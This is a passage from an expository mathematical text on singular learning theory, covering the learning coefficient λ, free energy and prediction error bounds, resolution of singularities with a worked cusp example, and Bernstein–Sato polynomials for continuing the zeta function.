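The other half needs a lower bound, so it has to rule out samples that make wrong parameters appear to fit too well. Watanabe's 1999 conference paper takes the largest value A of |ξ_n(w)| over all parameters. Since A√(nK) is at most (A² + nK)/2, nK_n is at least (nK − A²)/2 everywhere, and therefore F_n⁰ ≥ −log Z(n/2) − A²/2. Replacing n with n/2 lowers −log Z by only about λ log 2, so the proof still has to show that the mean of A² stays bounded as n grows. This is the difficult step, because ξ_n has √K in its denominator and K goes to zero near W₀. The proof writes f near each true parameter as a finite sum of terms gⱼ(w)fⱼ(x,w) and shows that K is at least a constant times the sum of the gⱼ². The numerator of ξ_n therefore vanishes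 at least as fast as its denominator.

These bounds keep the mean of F_n⁰ within a fixed distance of λ log n − (m−1) log log n. Watanabe's 2009 book, *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*, extended the analysis to F_n as a random variable, including the remainder's convergence to a limiting distribution.

### The prediction error

The generalization error G_n is the divergence from q to the Bayesian predictive density. If the model contains q and the conditions above hold, then

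E[G_n] = λ/n + o(1/n).

In the example with 100 parameters and n = 10,000, the expected error is about 0.005 for the regular model and 0.001 for the singular model with λ = 10. The multiplicity does not appear in the leading term of the expected error.

The expression λ/n looks like the increment of λ log n because the error is an increment of the free energy. The predictive density at the next observation is the marginal likelihood of n+1 observations divided by that of n, so minus its logarithm is F_{n+1} − F_n. Averaging this, and subtracting the entropy of q, gives the exact identity

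E[G_n] = E[F⁰_{n+1}] − E[F⁰_n].

The difference between λ log(n+1) and λ log n is approximately λ/n. This does not prove that the prediction error falls like λ/n, because the free-energy theorem allows a bounded error, which can change by far more than λ/n in a single step. Suppose the mean of F_n⁰ were λ log 2 times the whole-number part of log₂ n. It would always be within λ log 2 of λ log n, but its increments would be λ log 2 whenever n+1 was a power of two and zero otherwise, so the prediction error would not converge to zero.

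The expected errors of the first n predictions, starting from the prior, add up to E[F_n⁰]. By the free-energy theorem, this sum grows like λ log n when λ is finite, so if n·E[G_n] has a limit, the limit must be λ. Watanabe stated the 1999 result on the condition that this limit exists, and gave −(m−1)/(n log n) as the next term after λ/n if a full expansion exists. In the product model at n = 10,000, that term would make the error 22% smaller than λ/n.

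The later proof works with the posterior directly. In the rescaled variable t = nK, the posterior weight is proportional to t^(λ−1) exp(−t + √t ξ_n), and integration by parts gives

⟨t⟩ = λ + ½⟨√t ξ_n⟩,

where the angle brackets denote a posterior average. A single parameter drawn from the posterior therefore has an average divergence of ⟨t⟩/n. Bayesian prediction averages the densities before taking a logarithm, which lowers the error by V/(2n), where V is n times the posterior variance of the log ratio f, averaged over x. A second integration by parts, over the Gaussian process, shows that ⟨√t ξ_n⟩ and V have the same mean in the limit. The two corrections cancel on average, leaving λ/n.

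Half the mean of V is the singular fluctuation ν, which enters when the prediction method changes. A single posterior draw has an expected divergence of (λ + ν)/n. If the posterior uses the likelihood raised to a power β, called the inverse temperature, the Bayesian prediction error is

((λ − ν)/β + ν)/n,

according to Watanabe (2024), in *Review and Prospect of Algebraic Research in Equivalent Framework*. At β = 1, which is ordinary Bayesian inference, ν drops out. Maximum likelihood follows a different law, in which the error depends on the maximum of a Gaussian process over W₀, so λ alone does not predict how well a single fitted parameter performs.

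Yamada and Watanabe (2018), in *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases*, found a class of singular models for which both constants are explicit. In these models, K is comparable to a sum of g squared products of weights, with no weight appearing in more than one product. Then λ = ν = g/2 and m = d − g + 1, and the error is g/(2n) at every temperature. One example is y = ax² + b tanh(cx) + noise, where the true function is zero. Here K is comparable to a² + (bc)², so g = 2 and the error is 1/n, compared with 3/(2n) for a regular model with three weights.

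Replacing ax² with ax takes the model out of this class, because tanh(cx)/c approaches x as c shrinks, so the two terms can cancel. K is then comparable to (a + bc)² + b²c⁶. Taking a + bc as a new coordinate puts the two squares in separate variables, so their thresholds add and λ = 1/2 + 1/6 = 2/3.

### When the truth lies outside the model

If no parameter reproduces q, the zeta function uses K(w) − K(w₀) in place of K, where w₀ is now a parameter that minimises K. The free-energy formula keeps its form, with L_n evaluated at w₀. The expected prediction error becomes K(w₀) + λ/n, so more data shrinks λ/n towards zero but doesn't reduce K(w₀).

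The variance condition now has to be assumed. With f₀(x,w) = log[p(x|w₀)/p(x|w)], it requires

E[f₀²] ≤ c (K(w) − K(w₀))

for some constant c. The condition still holds automatically in the regular case, where the minimum is unique and K curves upwards in every direction. In other cases it can fail. One consequence of the condition is that all the best parameters must give the same distribution, since the right side is zero at each of them.

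Suppose the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the model contains normal distributions with variance 1 and a mean μ whose absolute value is between 1 and 2. The means 1 and −1 fit equally well, but they give different distributions. The log-likelihood ratio between them is 2ΣXᵢ, which has a standard deviation of 2√n, or 200 at n = 10,000. The posterior will favour whichever mean fits the sample better, so the free energy, relative to the loss at a fixed w₀, contains a random term of order √n, which is far larger than λ log n.

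### A bound for every sample size

The theorems above describe the limit of large n but give no threshold for how large n must be. PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the average risk of randomly drawn predictors, can provide guarantees at a fixed n. Wang and Yang (2026) combine it with the learning coefficient in *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Gibbs Posteriors via Singular Learning Theory*. Their Gibbs posterior Πₙ weights a parameter w by φ(w) exp(−ωnR_n(w)), where R_n is the sample average of any chosen loss and ω > 0 is a learning rate. Let R(w) be the expected loss minus its minimum, and let λ and m come from the zeta function of R.

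The main assumption concerns the excess loss ℓ on one observation. For constants L and b, and for every s with |s| ≤ 1/(2b), it requires

E[exp(s(ℓ − R))] ≤ exp(s²LR/2).

Then for any ω below the smaller of 2/L and 1/(2b), with probability at least 1 − δ,

∫ R dΠₙ ≤ 2/((1 − ωL/2)ωn) · [−log ∫ exp(−½(1 + ωL/2)ωnR) φ dw + log(2/δ)].

The integral on the right is the averaged evidence at a rescaled sample size, with R in place of K. Its asymptotics turn the square bracket into

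λ log n − (m−1) log log n + log(2/δ) + C₀,

where C₀ does not depend on n. The bound thus falls like (λ log n)/n, slower than the exact λ/n by a logarithm. It also concerns the average risk of single posterior draws and not the risk of the Bayesian prediction.

When the loss is −log p and the model contains q, the restriction on ω excludes ordinary Bayesian inference, because the variance of the log ratio is about 2K near W₀, which forces L to be at least 2 and ω to be below 1. The product model with inputs x = ±1 satisfies the assumption with L = 2 and any b. For ω = 1/2, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the first form of the bound gives 0.0050. The posterior average of K is at most about 1.5/n, or 0.00015, so the bound is more than 30 times too large even in this favourable case.

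Wang and Yang apply the theorem to matrix completion, which recovers a d₁×d₂ matrix of rank r from noisy entries. They model the matrix as the product of a d₁×H and an H×d₂ matrix, and find λ = (Hd₂ − Hr + d₁r)/2 when H ≤ d₁ − d₂ + r. For a 1000×20 matrix of rank 2 with H = 10, λ is 1,090, while half the parameter count is 5,100. But the bound also has an additive constant that may be of order H²(d₁+d₂) log(rd₁d₂). In this example that is about a million, while λ log n is about 15,000 at n = 10⁶. So the analysis shows how the bound grows with n, but the λ term may not dominate the bound at practical sample sizes.

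For networks of rectified linear units, the paper uses an existing result that λ is at most half the number of parameters in the smallest network that computes the true function. Extra units and layers do not raise this bound, though the additive constant may still depend on them.

### Code length

The free energy is also a code length. A code built from the marginal likelihood uses, on average, E[F_n⁰] more nats than one built from the unknown q. In the example with 100 parameters, the logarithmic penalties of 460 and 92 nats equal 664 and 133 bits.

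*Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals*, by Will Troiani and Daniel Murfet, extends this connection to programs. The Solomonoff distribution M gives a binary string z the probability that a universal Turing machine, fed random bits, produces an output beginning with z. A program of ℓ bits contributes 2^(−ℓ), so strings with short programs have high probability. The theorem covers models whose observations are strings of a fixed number of bits. Their probabilities must be computable, bounded below by a positive constant, and Lipschitz in w, which means that they change by at most a constant times the change in w. The prior masses of small cubes must also be computable. For every sequence z of n observations,

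M(z) ≥ 2^(−ℓ) e^(−π²/6) Zₙ,

where Zₙ is the marginal likelihood of z and ℓ is now the length of one fixed program that depends on the model but not on n or z. If the data are independent draws from q and Watanabe's conditions hold, then

−log M(X₁⋯Xₙ) ≤ nL_n(w₀) + λ log n − (m−1) log log n + O_p(1).

The proof constructs a program that samples from the model. The program uses its random bits to choose a small cube of parameters according to the prior, then generates each observation from the centre of the current cube. It keeps dividing the cube fast enough that using the centre changes the log-probability of observation t by at most 1/t². These errors total at most π²/6 over any number of observations, so a single program works for every n.

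The result is an upper bound, and other programs can give a tighter one. If q is computable, a program can sample from q directly without searching for the parameter. When the model contains q, this gives −log M(X₁⋯Xₙ) ≤ nL_n(w₀) plus a constant, with no logarithmic term. Here λ measures the extra log loss from learning q through the model, which M does not incur.

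## Why are the poles negative rational numbers, and how is the largest one found?

The divergences in the examples so far were either monomials, such as a²b², or became simple after one obvious substitution. Most divergences mix their variables in ways that no single obvious substitution can simplify. Heisuke Hironaka's 1964 theorem on resolution of singularities shows that a finite collection of substitutions, each covering part of the parameter space, is always enough. In the new coordinates, K is a monomial times a nonvanishing factor, and the poles of the zeta function can be read from the exponents.

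### Turning K into a monomial

Near any true parameter, the theorem supplies a d-dimensional space M and an analytic map g from M onto a neighbourhood of that parameter. Each point of M that g sends into W₀ has a chart, a system of local coordinates u = (u₁, …, u_d), in which

K(g(u)) = a(u) · u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d),

|det g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁^(h₁) ⋯ u_d^(h_d)|.

The functions a and b are positive and analytic, and the k_j and h_j are nonnegative integers. The second line is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which g rescales volume. Lin lists two more properties that make g suitable for integration. It is one-to-one away from W₀, which has zero volume, so the change of variables counts no region twice. It is also proper, meaning that the preimage in M of any compact set is compact, so finitely many charts are enough.

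The exponents of K are even because K is never negative. If u_j had an odd exponent, K would change sign as u_j passed through zero with the other coordinates held at nonzero values. *Poles of Archimedean zeta functions for analytic mappings* (León-Cardenal, Veys and Zúñiga-Galindo, 2010) shows that when K is a sum of squares f₁² + … + fᵣ², the same map g also gives f₁, …, fᵣ a common monomial factor, and the exponents of K are twice the exponents of this factor.

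The basic step in constructing g is the blow-up. At the origin of the plane, it consists of two substitutions, (a, b) = (u, uv) and (a, b) = (uv, v). The first has Jacobian u and collapses the line u = 0 to the origin. Each point on that line corresponds to a direction of approach, because v is the slope b/a. The second covers the vertical direction, which the first misses. A blow-up therefore serves the same purpose as polar coordinates but uses only polynomials. The first substitution turns the divergence of a regular model, K = a² + b², into u²(1 + v²), a monomial times a positive factor. With d parameters, the corresponding substitution gives u² times a positive factor, with Jacobian u^(d−1).

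### From exponents to candidate poles

To use the charts in an integral, we need to avoid double counting where they overlap. A partition of unity does this. It is a set of smooth, non-negative functions, one for each chart, that add up to 1 at every point. Multiplying the integrand by these functions splits ζ into a finite sum of integrals, one per chart. If W has a boundary, Lin resolves the boundary inequalities together with K, so that each integral still runs over regions where every coordinate has a fixed sign. The same treatment handles a prior that vanishes on W₀, whose exponents add to the h_j. Each piece of ζ then has the form

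∫ u₁^(2k₁z+h₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_dz+h_d) ψ(u, z) du, over [0,1]^d,

where the smooth function ψ collects the prior, the partition function and the positive factors a(u)^z and b(u).

With one variable, ψ has a Taylor expansion c₀ + c₁u + c₂u² + … at zero, and each term gives an elementary integral:

∫₀¹ u^(2kz+h) · c_i u^i du = c_i / (2kz + h + 1 + i).

The right side makes sense for every z except −(h+1+i)/(2k). If we stop the expansion after the term in u^s, the remainder is of order u^(s+1), and its integral converges whenever the real part of z exceeds −(h+s+2)/(2k). Taking more terms moves this limit as far left as we like, so the integral continues to the whole plane. With several variables we expand in one coordinate after another. The possible poles of ζ are therefore

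−(h_j + 1 + i)/(2k_j), for i = 0, 1, 2, …,

where j runs over the coordinates with k_j > 0 in every chart. These numbers are negative and rational because h_j and i are non-negative whole numbers and k_j is a positive one. Each coordinate can contribute at most one factor to the denominator at a given z, so no pole has order above d.

Bernstein and Gel'fand, and independently Atiyah, proved the continuation using resolution of singularities. Bernstein later proved it without resolution, using the polynomial b(s).

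In each chart, the candidate nearest zero comes from i = 0 and the coordinate with the smallest ratio. If the prior is positive on W₀, this leads to the rule for the learning coefficient:

λ = the minimum of (h_j + 1)/(2k_j), over all charts and all j with k_j > 0.

The multiplicity m is the largest number of coordinates that attain this minimum in a single chart. The rule agrees with the earlier results. The blow-up of the regular model has 2k = 2 and h = d − 1, so its ratio is d/2, and both coordinates of the product model have ratio 1/2.

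### Why the largest pole survives

The rule works only if the largest candidate is a pole. Since ζ is a sum over charts, a pole in one chart could cancel a pole in another, but this cannot happen at −λ because the integrand is positive.

Suppose that u₁, …, uᵣ are the coordinates that attain the minimum in some chart. As z approaches −λ from the right, (z + λ)^r times that chart's integral tends to

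1/(2k₁ ⋯ 2kᵣ) · ∫ ψ(0, …, 0, u_{r+1}, …, u_d, −λ) · Π_{j>r} u_j^(h_j − 2k_jλ) du_{r+1} ⋯ du_d.

The remaining coordinates have ratios larger than λ or have k_j = 0, so their exponents h_j − 2k_jλ exceed −1 and the integral is finite. The integral is positive because ψ is non-negative and we can choose the partition so that ψ is positive at the centre of the chart. Charts with r = m therefore contribute positive multiples of 1/(z + λ)^m, and the contributions from other charts grow more slowly as z approaches −λ. León-Cardenal and colleagues state the result for any smooth non-negative weight whose support reaches the part of W₀ where the minimum occurs.

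Positivity also makes a partial resolution useful. If K is a monomial in one chart, the other charts add only nonnegative terms to the integral, so λ is at most the smallest ratio found in that chart. A complete resolution is generally hard to find, so *Stochastic complexity of Bayesian networks* (2012) obtains an upper bound on λ for Bayesian networks this way.

The argument breaks down at a later candidate −μ for two reasons. The coefficient may involve derivatives of ψ, which can have either sign. Some of the exponents h_j − 2k_jμ may also be −1 or less, in which case the integral over the remaining coordinates diverges and is defined only by analytic continuation, whose value can be negative or zero.

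One parameter is enough to produce a cancellation. Let K = w², with the prior density (2 + w)/4 on [−1, 1]. The two halves of the interval contribute

½/(2z+1) + ¼/(2z+2) from w > 0, and ½/(2z+1) − ¼/(2z+2) from w < 0.

Each half has poles at −1/2 and −1. In their sum, 1/(2z+1), the positive terms at −1/2 add and the poles at −1 cancel. With more parameters, predicting which candidate poles survive becomes hard. *The monodromy conjecture for plane meromorphic germs* (2013), which studies related zeta functions, reports that many candidates cancel and that no general geometric criterion identifies the true poles. For functions of complex variables, *Archimedean zeta functions, singularities, and Hodge theory* (2024) also deduces the largest pole from the positivity of a convergent integral. However, it relies on Hodge theory to prove a similar positivity for a finer invariant, the minimal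 exponent.

### Why the choice of resolution does not matter

A function K has many resolutions, since we can always blow up again after reaching a monomial. Their charts and exponents differ, but they all give the same λ and m because the zeta function and its largest pole are defined without any resolution. *On real log canonical thresholds* (Saito, 2007), which answers questions from Watanabe, defines the threshold by local integrability and proves that, for every resolution, the minimum of the ratios equals this threshold.

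The arithmetic of an unnecessary blow-up shows how the formula protects itself. Take two coordinates with ratios (h₁+1)/(2k₁) and (h₂+1)/(2k₂), and blow up the point where both are zero. With u₁ = s and u₂ = st, K acquires the factor s^(2k₁+2k₂) and the Jacobian acquires s^(h₁+h₂+1). The new ratio is

(h₁ + h₂ + 2)/(2k₁ + 2k₂),

which always lies between the two old ones and so cannot be a new minimum. If both old ratios equal λ, the new one does too. But the line s = 0 now separates the two old lines, which no longer meet, and at most two of the three cross at any point. The multiplicity therefore remains 2.

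### A cusp, worked through

The regression y = (a² − b³)x + noise has divergence K = (a² − b³)² when E[x²] = 1, the noise variance is 1/2 and the true function is zero. The set W₀ is the curve a² = b³, which has a sharp point, or cusp, at the origin. *Estimation of calculation errors and resolution of singularities* (Fadinger-Held and Windisch, 2026) resolves a² − b³ in three blow-ups. Since K is the square of a² − b³, its exponents are twice those of a² − b³.

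Blowing up a point of the plane creates a new line. On that line, K's exponent is its lowest total degree at the point, and the Jacobian's exponent is the lowest total degree of the existing Jacobian at the point, plus one.

1. At the origin, the lowest-degree term of K is a⁴, and there is no Jacobian yet. The first blow-up therefore creates a line E₁ with exponents 4 and 1. In the chart a = pb, K is b⁴(p² − b)² and the Jacobian is b. The curve is now the smooth parabola b = p², but it is tangent to E₁, the line b = 0, so the two cannot both serve as coordinate axes.
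2. At the point of tangency, K has lowest degree 4 + 2 = 6 and the Jacobian has degree 1. The second blow-up creates E₂ with exponents 6 and 2. In the chart b = pq, K is p⁶q⁴(p − q)² and the Jacobian is p²q. Three lines now cross at one point: E₂ at p = 0, E₁ at q = 0 and the curve at p = q. Two coordinates cannot turn three lines into axes.
3. At this triple point, K has degree 6 + 4 + 2 = 12 and the Jacobian has degree 2 + 1 = 3. The third blow-up creates E₃ with exponents 12 and 4, and separates the other three lines.

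In one of the final charts, the combined substitution is a = u³v and b = u²v, and we can check it directly:

K = (u⁶v² − u⁶v³)² = u¹² v⁴ (1 − v)², with Jacobian u⁴v.

Here E₃ is the line u = 0, E₁ is v = 0 and the curve is v = 1. E₂ appears in the neighbouring chart, given by a = r²s³ and b = rs², where K = r⁶s¹²(r − 1)² and the Jacobian is r²s⁴.

| Component | Where it comes from | Exponent of K, 2k | Jacobian exponent, h | Ratio (h+1)/(2k) |
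|---|---|---|---|---|
| E₁ | first blow-up | 4 | 1 | 2/4 |
| E₂ | second blow-up | 6 | 2 | 3/6 |
| E₃ | third blow-up | 12 | 4 | 5/12 |
| Curve | a² = b³ itself | 2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The smallest ratio is 5/12 and only E₃ attains it, so λ = 5/12 and m = 1. Stopping after the first or second blow-up would give only the bound λ ≤ 1/2. Jaudon (2026), in *Real log canonical thresholds and real log canonical thresholds with signs*, gives a threshold of 5/6 for the cusp a² − b³, which is twice the threshold of its square.

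A scaling argument confirms the result without any blow-ups. Setting a = t^(1/4)a′ and b = t^(1/6)b′ turns the condition K < t into (a′² − b′³)² < 1, and it multiplies areas by t^(1/4+1/6) = t^(5/12). The region in the new variables stretches to infinity along the curve, but it narrows fast enough to have a finite area of about 7.96. For a uniform prior on [−1,1]², cutting off the part outside the square gives

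V(t) ≈ 1.99 t^(5/12) − t^(1/2).

The second term comes from the pole at −1/2, whose coefficient is negative. Because the two exponents differ by only 1/12, this term is still 23% of the first at t = 10⁻⁴.

The cusp also shows that the list of candidates can overstate the poles. At the crossing of E₁ and E₃, −1/2 is a candidate for both, from E₁ with i = 0 and E₃ with i = 1, so the list allows a double pole. But the volume contains no term t^(1/2) log t, so the pole is simple. By scaling, a term aⁱbʲ in the Taylor expansion of the prior at the origin can make E₃ contribute a pole only at −(5 + 3i + 2j)/12, and 3i + 2j is never 1, so E₃ contributes no pole at −1/2. E₂ and E₃ also share the candidate −2/3, but a pole there would require i = 1 and j = 0. Since K is even in a, the contributions of that term from a > 0 and a < 0 cancel, so no smooth prior with the origin in the interior of W produces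 a pole at −2/3.

### An exact algorithm for two parameters

Finding the right blow-ups by hand takes ingenuity, and general resolution algorithms are slow. For models with two parameters, Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues found an algorithm that avoids resolution. It takes a polynomial f(x,y) with rational coefficients and returns its exact threshold at the origin as a fraction, but not the multiplicity.

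The method uses the Newton polygon of f. This is the convex hull of the region consisting of the point (α, β) for every monomial x^α y^β in f and everything above and to the right of these points. The diagonal enters the polygon at a point (δ, δ). The terms of f along each edge form, after rescaling, a polynomial in one variable. If none of these polynomials has a root of multiplicity greater than δ, the threshold is 1/δ. For (a² − b³)², the points are (4,0), (2,3) and (0,6), all on one edge. The diagonal crosses this edge at δ = 12/5, and the repeated roots have multiplicity 2, so the threshold is found at the first step to be 5/12.

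If f fails the test, the algorithm uses the root that caused the failure to choose a substitution y → y + cx^p, then repeats the test. For example, (y − x²)² has δ = 4/3 but fails because it has a double root, so 1/δ = 3/4 is not the threshold. Replacing y with y + x² gives y², which passes with δ = 2, so the threshold is 1/2.

Earlier versions of this method, which go back to Varchenko in 1976, can run forever. Take f = ((1 − x)y − x)², which is zero on the curve y = x + x² + x³ + …. Each substitution removes one term of the series and leaves a double root, so the test never succeeds. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues prove that fewer than (d_y + ½)d_x steps are enough, where d_x and d_y are the degrees of f in x and y. If f still fails the test after that many steps, the threshold is 1 divided by the multiplicity of the root that makes it fail, which gives 1/2 in this example. The running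 time is at most about d_x²d_y⁴ arithmetic operations, up to logarithmic factors.

They tried the algorithm on networks that apply the same 2×2 weight matrix L times, raising each value to the power r between layers. The matrix entries are polynomials in two parameters, and the true function is zero. In all twelve cases that finished within an hour, the learning coefficient at the origin was

λ = 3(r − 1) / (4(r^L − 1)).

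With r = 2, it falls from 3/4 for one layer to 3/124 for five, although the number of parameters stays at two. A common sampling-based estimator, run with the same settings throughout, was 9.7% too low for one layer and 75% too low for five. Such estimators are sensitive to their settings, so the comparison is better evidence that exact values are useful for calibration than of how well a tuned estimator would do.

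The algorithm has limits besides the missing multiplicity. K is often not a polynomial, so the user must first find a polynomial that stays between two constant multiples of it. The algorithm also works only at the origin, so finding the smallest threshold over a whole region requires moving each singular point of the zero set to the origin in turn. There are finitely many such points, but their coordinates may be irrational, and the algorithm does not yet handle the resulting polynomials.

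The largest restriction is the number of parameters. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues know of no algorithm for the real threshold in higher dimensions that avoids resolution, and the best known bound on the complexity of Hironaka's procedure grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. Still, Fadinger-Held and Windisch used the computer algebra system Macaulay2 to find thresholds for polynomials in six and eight variables that measure the error from averaging ratios instead of dividing totals. Their computer could not handle the next polynomial in the family, which has ten variables.

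## How does the Bernstein–Sato polynomial extend the zeta function?

Resolution of singularities is one of two ways to continue the zeta function beyond the half-plane where its integral converges. The other leaves K as it is and uses a differential operator to raise its exponent. Both answer a question that Israel Gel'fand asked in 1954, at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Amsterdam. Let f be a real polynomial in several variables, and let φ be a test function, which is a smooth function that is zero outside a bounded region. The integral

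I(s) = ∫ |f(x)|^s φ(x) dx

converges when the real part of s is positive. Gel'fand asked whether I(s) extends to the whole complex plane as a meromorphic function, one whose only singularities are poles. If f is the divergence K and φ is the prior, I(s) is the zeta function of learning theory.

### Gel'fand's question and its answers

The question came from linear partial differential equations with constant coefficients, as Veys (2024) explains in *Introduction to the monodromy conjecture*. Solving such an equation for a point source is enough to solve it for any source. The Fourier transform turns the differential operator into multiplication by a polynomial f, so the task becomes dividing 1 by f. The function 1/f may not be integrable near the zeros of f, but the analytic continuation of f^s provides a substitute. If f ≥ 0, this continuation can be expanded in powers of s + 1, and the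 coefficients are distributions, which are rules that assign a number to each test function. Multiplying the expansion by f gives f^(s+1), which equals 1 at s = −1, so the constant term T satisfies fT = 1.

Both tools that settled the question came after 1954. Once Hironaka's theorem appeared, Gel'fand suggested using it to reduce f to a monomial, according to Greenblatt's *An Elementary Proof of the Meromorphy of ∫f^z for real-analytic f* (2007). Joseph Bernstein and Gel'fand's son Sergei did this in 1969 for polynomials on all of ℝⁿ. Michael Atiyah did it in 1970 for non-negative analytic functions on regions with analytic boundaries, a case that includes K. Bernstein then found a proof without Hironaka's theorem, in papers from 1971 and 1972. He had already treated certain polynomials in a 1968 paper, which is listed in the bibliography of *Archimedean Zeta Functions and Oscillatory Integrals*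 (2021).

Bernstein's proof depends on a polynomial b(s) that Mikio Sato had found independently. Accounts of Sato's motive differ. According to *Survey on the D-module f^s* (2015), Sato introduced b(s) to answer Gel'fand's question. Àlvarez Montaner, Jeffries and Núñez-Betancourt (2021), in *Bernstein-Sato Polynomials in Commutative Algebra*, trace it to Sato's theory of prehomogeneous vector spaces, which are spaces with a group of linear symmetries that can move almost any point to almost any other.

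### The functional equation

Differentiating a power of x lowers the exponent by one: d/dx x^(s+1) = (s+1) x^s. Bernstein's theorem is that every nonzero polynomial f has an equation of this form,

b(s) f^s = P(s) f^(s+1),

where b(s) is a nonzero polynomial in s alone. P(s) is a differential operator, a finite sum of partial derivatives whose coefficients are polynomials in s and the variables. For f = x², two derivatives are enough:

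d²/dx² x^(2s+2) = (2s+2)(2s+1) x^(2s) = 4(s+1)(s+½) x^(2s),

so we can take P = ¼ d²/dx² and b(s) = (s+1)(s+½).

If two polynomials satisfy such equations for the same f, so do their sum and any polynomial multiple of either. Every possible b(s) is therefore a multiple of the one with the lowest degree. That polynomial, scaled so that its leading coefficient is 1, is the Bernstein–Sato polynomial of f, or b-function.

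If f has a zero, real or complex, then −1 is a root of b. At s = −1, the right side of the equation is P(−1) applied to the constant 1, which is a polynomial. The left side is b(−1)/f, which is a polynomial only if b(−1) = 0.

### Moving left one unit at a time

The continuation argument generalises the textbook continuation of the Gamma function. Integration by parts gives Γ(z+1) = zΓ(z), and dividing by z extends Γ to a strip one unit further to the left. For the zeta function, we assume that the prior φ is a test function and K satisfies the functional equation.

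1. Multiply ζ(z) by b(z) and substitute the functional equation:

   b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ [P(z) K^(z+1)] φ dw.

2. Integrate by parts to move every derivative from K^(z+1) onto φ. Each derivative changes the sign. If P*(z) denotes the resulting operator, called the adjoint of P(z), then

   b(z) ζ(z) = ∫ K^(z+1) P*(z)φ dw.

3. Divide by b(z). The integral on the right converges whenever the real part of z exceeds −1, so this defines ζ on a larger half-plane. The only possible poles there are roots of b(z).

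4. Repeat the argument with P*(z)φ as the new test function and z + 1 as the new exponent.

After r rounds,

ζ(z) = 1/[b(z) b(z+1) ⋯ b(z+r−1)] · ∫ K^(z+r) φ_r(w,z) dw,

where φ_r is a test function in w and a polynomial in z. The formula is valid when the real part of z exceeds −r, and r can be as large as we like. Every pole of ζ therefore has the form α − k, where α is a root of b and k = 0, 1, 2, ….

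The integration by parts needs care at W₀, where derivatives of K^(z+1) can be infinite. Saito first takes the real part of z to be larger than the order of P, so that the derivatives are continuous everywhere. Both sides of the equation in step 2 are holomorphic when the real part of z is positive, so their agreement for large real parts extends to the whole half-plane.

For K = x² on the whole line, one round gives

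ζ(z) = 1/[4(z+1)(z+½)] · ∫ |x|^(2z+2) φ″(x) dx.

At z = −½ the integral is ∫ |x| φ″ dx, which equals 2φ(0), so the zeta function behaves like φ(0)/(z+½) near its largest pole. The residue depends only on the prior density at the true parameter, even though the formula integrates φ″ over all x.

The formula for ζ after r rounds also bounds the growth of ζ. On a vertical line, the absolute value of K^(z+r) is constant and φ_r grows like a power of |z|, so away from the poles ζ grows no faster than a power of the imaginary part of z. The theorem for recovering the volume V(t) from ζ by moving the line of integration requires such a bound.

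A finer version, which Veys quotes, also bounds the order of the poles. If b(s) is the product of the factors s + μ, then ζ(z) divided by the product of the functions Γ(z+μ) has no poles. Since each Γ(z+μ) has simple poles at −μ, −μ−1, −μ−2 and so on, the order of a pole of ζ is at most the number of these gamma functions that have a pole there. The argument also works for smooth priors that decay very fast instead of vanishing outside a bounded region. For example, with K = x² and the Gaussian prior density e^(−x²)/√π, the zeta function is Γ(z+½)/√π.

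### Where the argument uses the prior

Moving derivatives onto the prior requires the prior to have them. Take K = x² and the prior density ¾√|x| on [−1,1], which has a sharp point at zero. Direct integration gives

ζ(z) = ¾/(z+¾).

The polynomial b(s) = (s+1)(s+½) allows poles only at negative multiples of ½, so it does not account for the pole at −¾. That pole arises because φ″ grows like |x|^(−3/2) near zero, which makes the integral of |x|^(2z+2) φ″ diverge at z = −¾. With a smooth prior, the integral would converge for Re z > −3/2.

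Integration by parts also produces boundary terms unless the prior vanishes near the boundary of W. With K = x² and the uniform prior on [0,1], φ″ is zero inside the interval, so the formula without boundary terms would give ζ = 0. The endpoint x = 1 contributes 2(z+1), and therefore

4(z+1)(z+½) ζ(z) = 2(z+1), or ζ(z) = 1/(2z+1).

The entire zeta function comes from the boundary term. The endpoint x = 0 contributes nothing, because K^(z+1) and its first derivative vanish there when the real part of z is large.

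In general, a piece of the boundary inside W₀ adds no terms, and a piece where K is positive adds terms with no poles of their own. Extra poles can arise where the boundary meets W₀ without lying in it. In the product model on [0,1]², the edge a = 1 meets W₀ in this way at (1,0). On that edge K equals b², whose zeta function has no poles outside the list for a²b².

A curved boundary can be worse. Let K = a² + b² on the region where 0 ≤ a ≤ 1 and 0 ≤ b ≤ a², with a uniform prior. The true parameter is the origin, at the tip of a narrow cusp. Substituting b = a²t turns ζ into a constant times

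∫₀¹ ∫₀¹ a^(2z+2) (1 + a²t²)^z da dt,

whose largest pole is at −3/2. The b-function of a² + b² is (s+1)², as the next calculation will confirm, so it allows poles only at negative integers. The pole at −3/2 comes from the shape of the region.

### A sum of squares and the product model

For a regular model, K becomes f = w₁² + … + w_d² in suitable coordinates. Differentiating f^(s+1) twice with respect to w_i gives

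∂_i² f^(s+1) = 2(s+1) f^s + 4s(s+1) w_i² f^(s−1).

Adding these over i turns the sum of the w_i² into f, so the Laplacian Δ = ∂₁² + … + ∂_d² satisfies

Δ f^(s+1) = [2d(s+1) + 4s(s+1)] f^s = 4(s+1)(s+d/2) f^s.

Hence P = ¼Δ and b(s) = (s+1)(s+d/2), and −d/2 is the pole that gives λ = d/2.

With three parameters, one round of the continuation gives

ζ(z) = 1/[4(z+1)(z+3/2)] · ∫ r^(2z+2) Δφ dw,

where r is the distance from the origin. At z = −3/2 the integral becomes ∫ Δφ/r dw = −4πφ(0), the identity behind the electric potential of a point charge. The leading coefficient of ζ there is therefore 2πφ(0). At z = −1 the integral is ∫ Δφ dw = 0, so this root of b is not a pole.

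For the product model, K = a²b², and the polynomial b(s) has nothing to do with the weight b. The two weights separate, and each contributes the one-variable calculation for x²:

∂_a² ∂_b² (a²b²)^(s+1) = 16 (s+1)² (s+½)² (a²b²)^s.

So P = (1/16) ∂_a² ∂_b² and b(s) = (s+1)²(s+½)². If both weights are non-negative and φ vanishes for large weights,

ζ(z) = 1/[16(z+1)²(z+½)²] · ∫∫ a^(2z+2) b^(2z+2) ∂_a² ∂_b² φ da db.

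At z = −½ the double integral is φ(0,0), so ζ behaves like ¼φ(0,0)/(z+½)² near that point. This agrees with the zeta function 1/(2z+1)² of the uniform prior. The coefficient of the double pole depends on the prior density only through its value at the corner.

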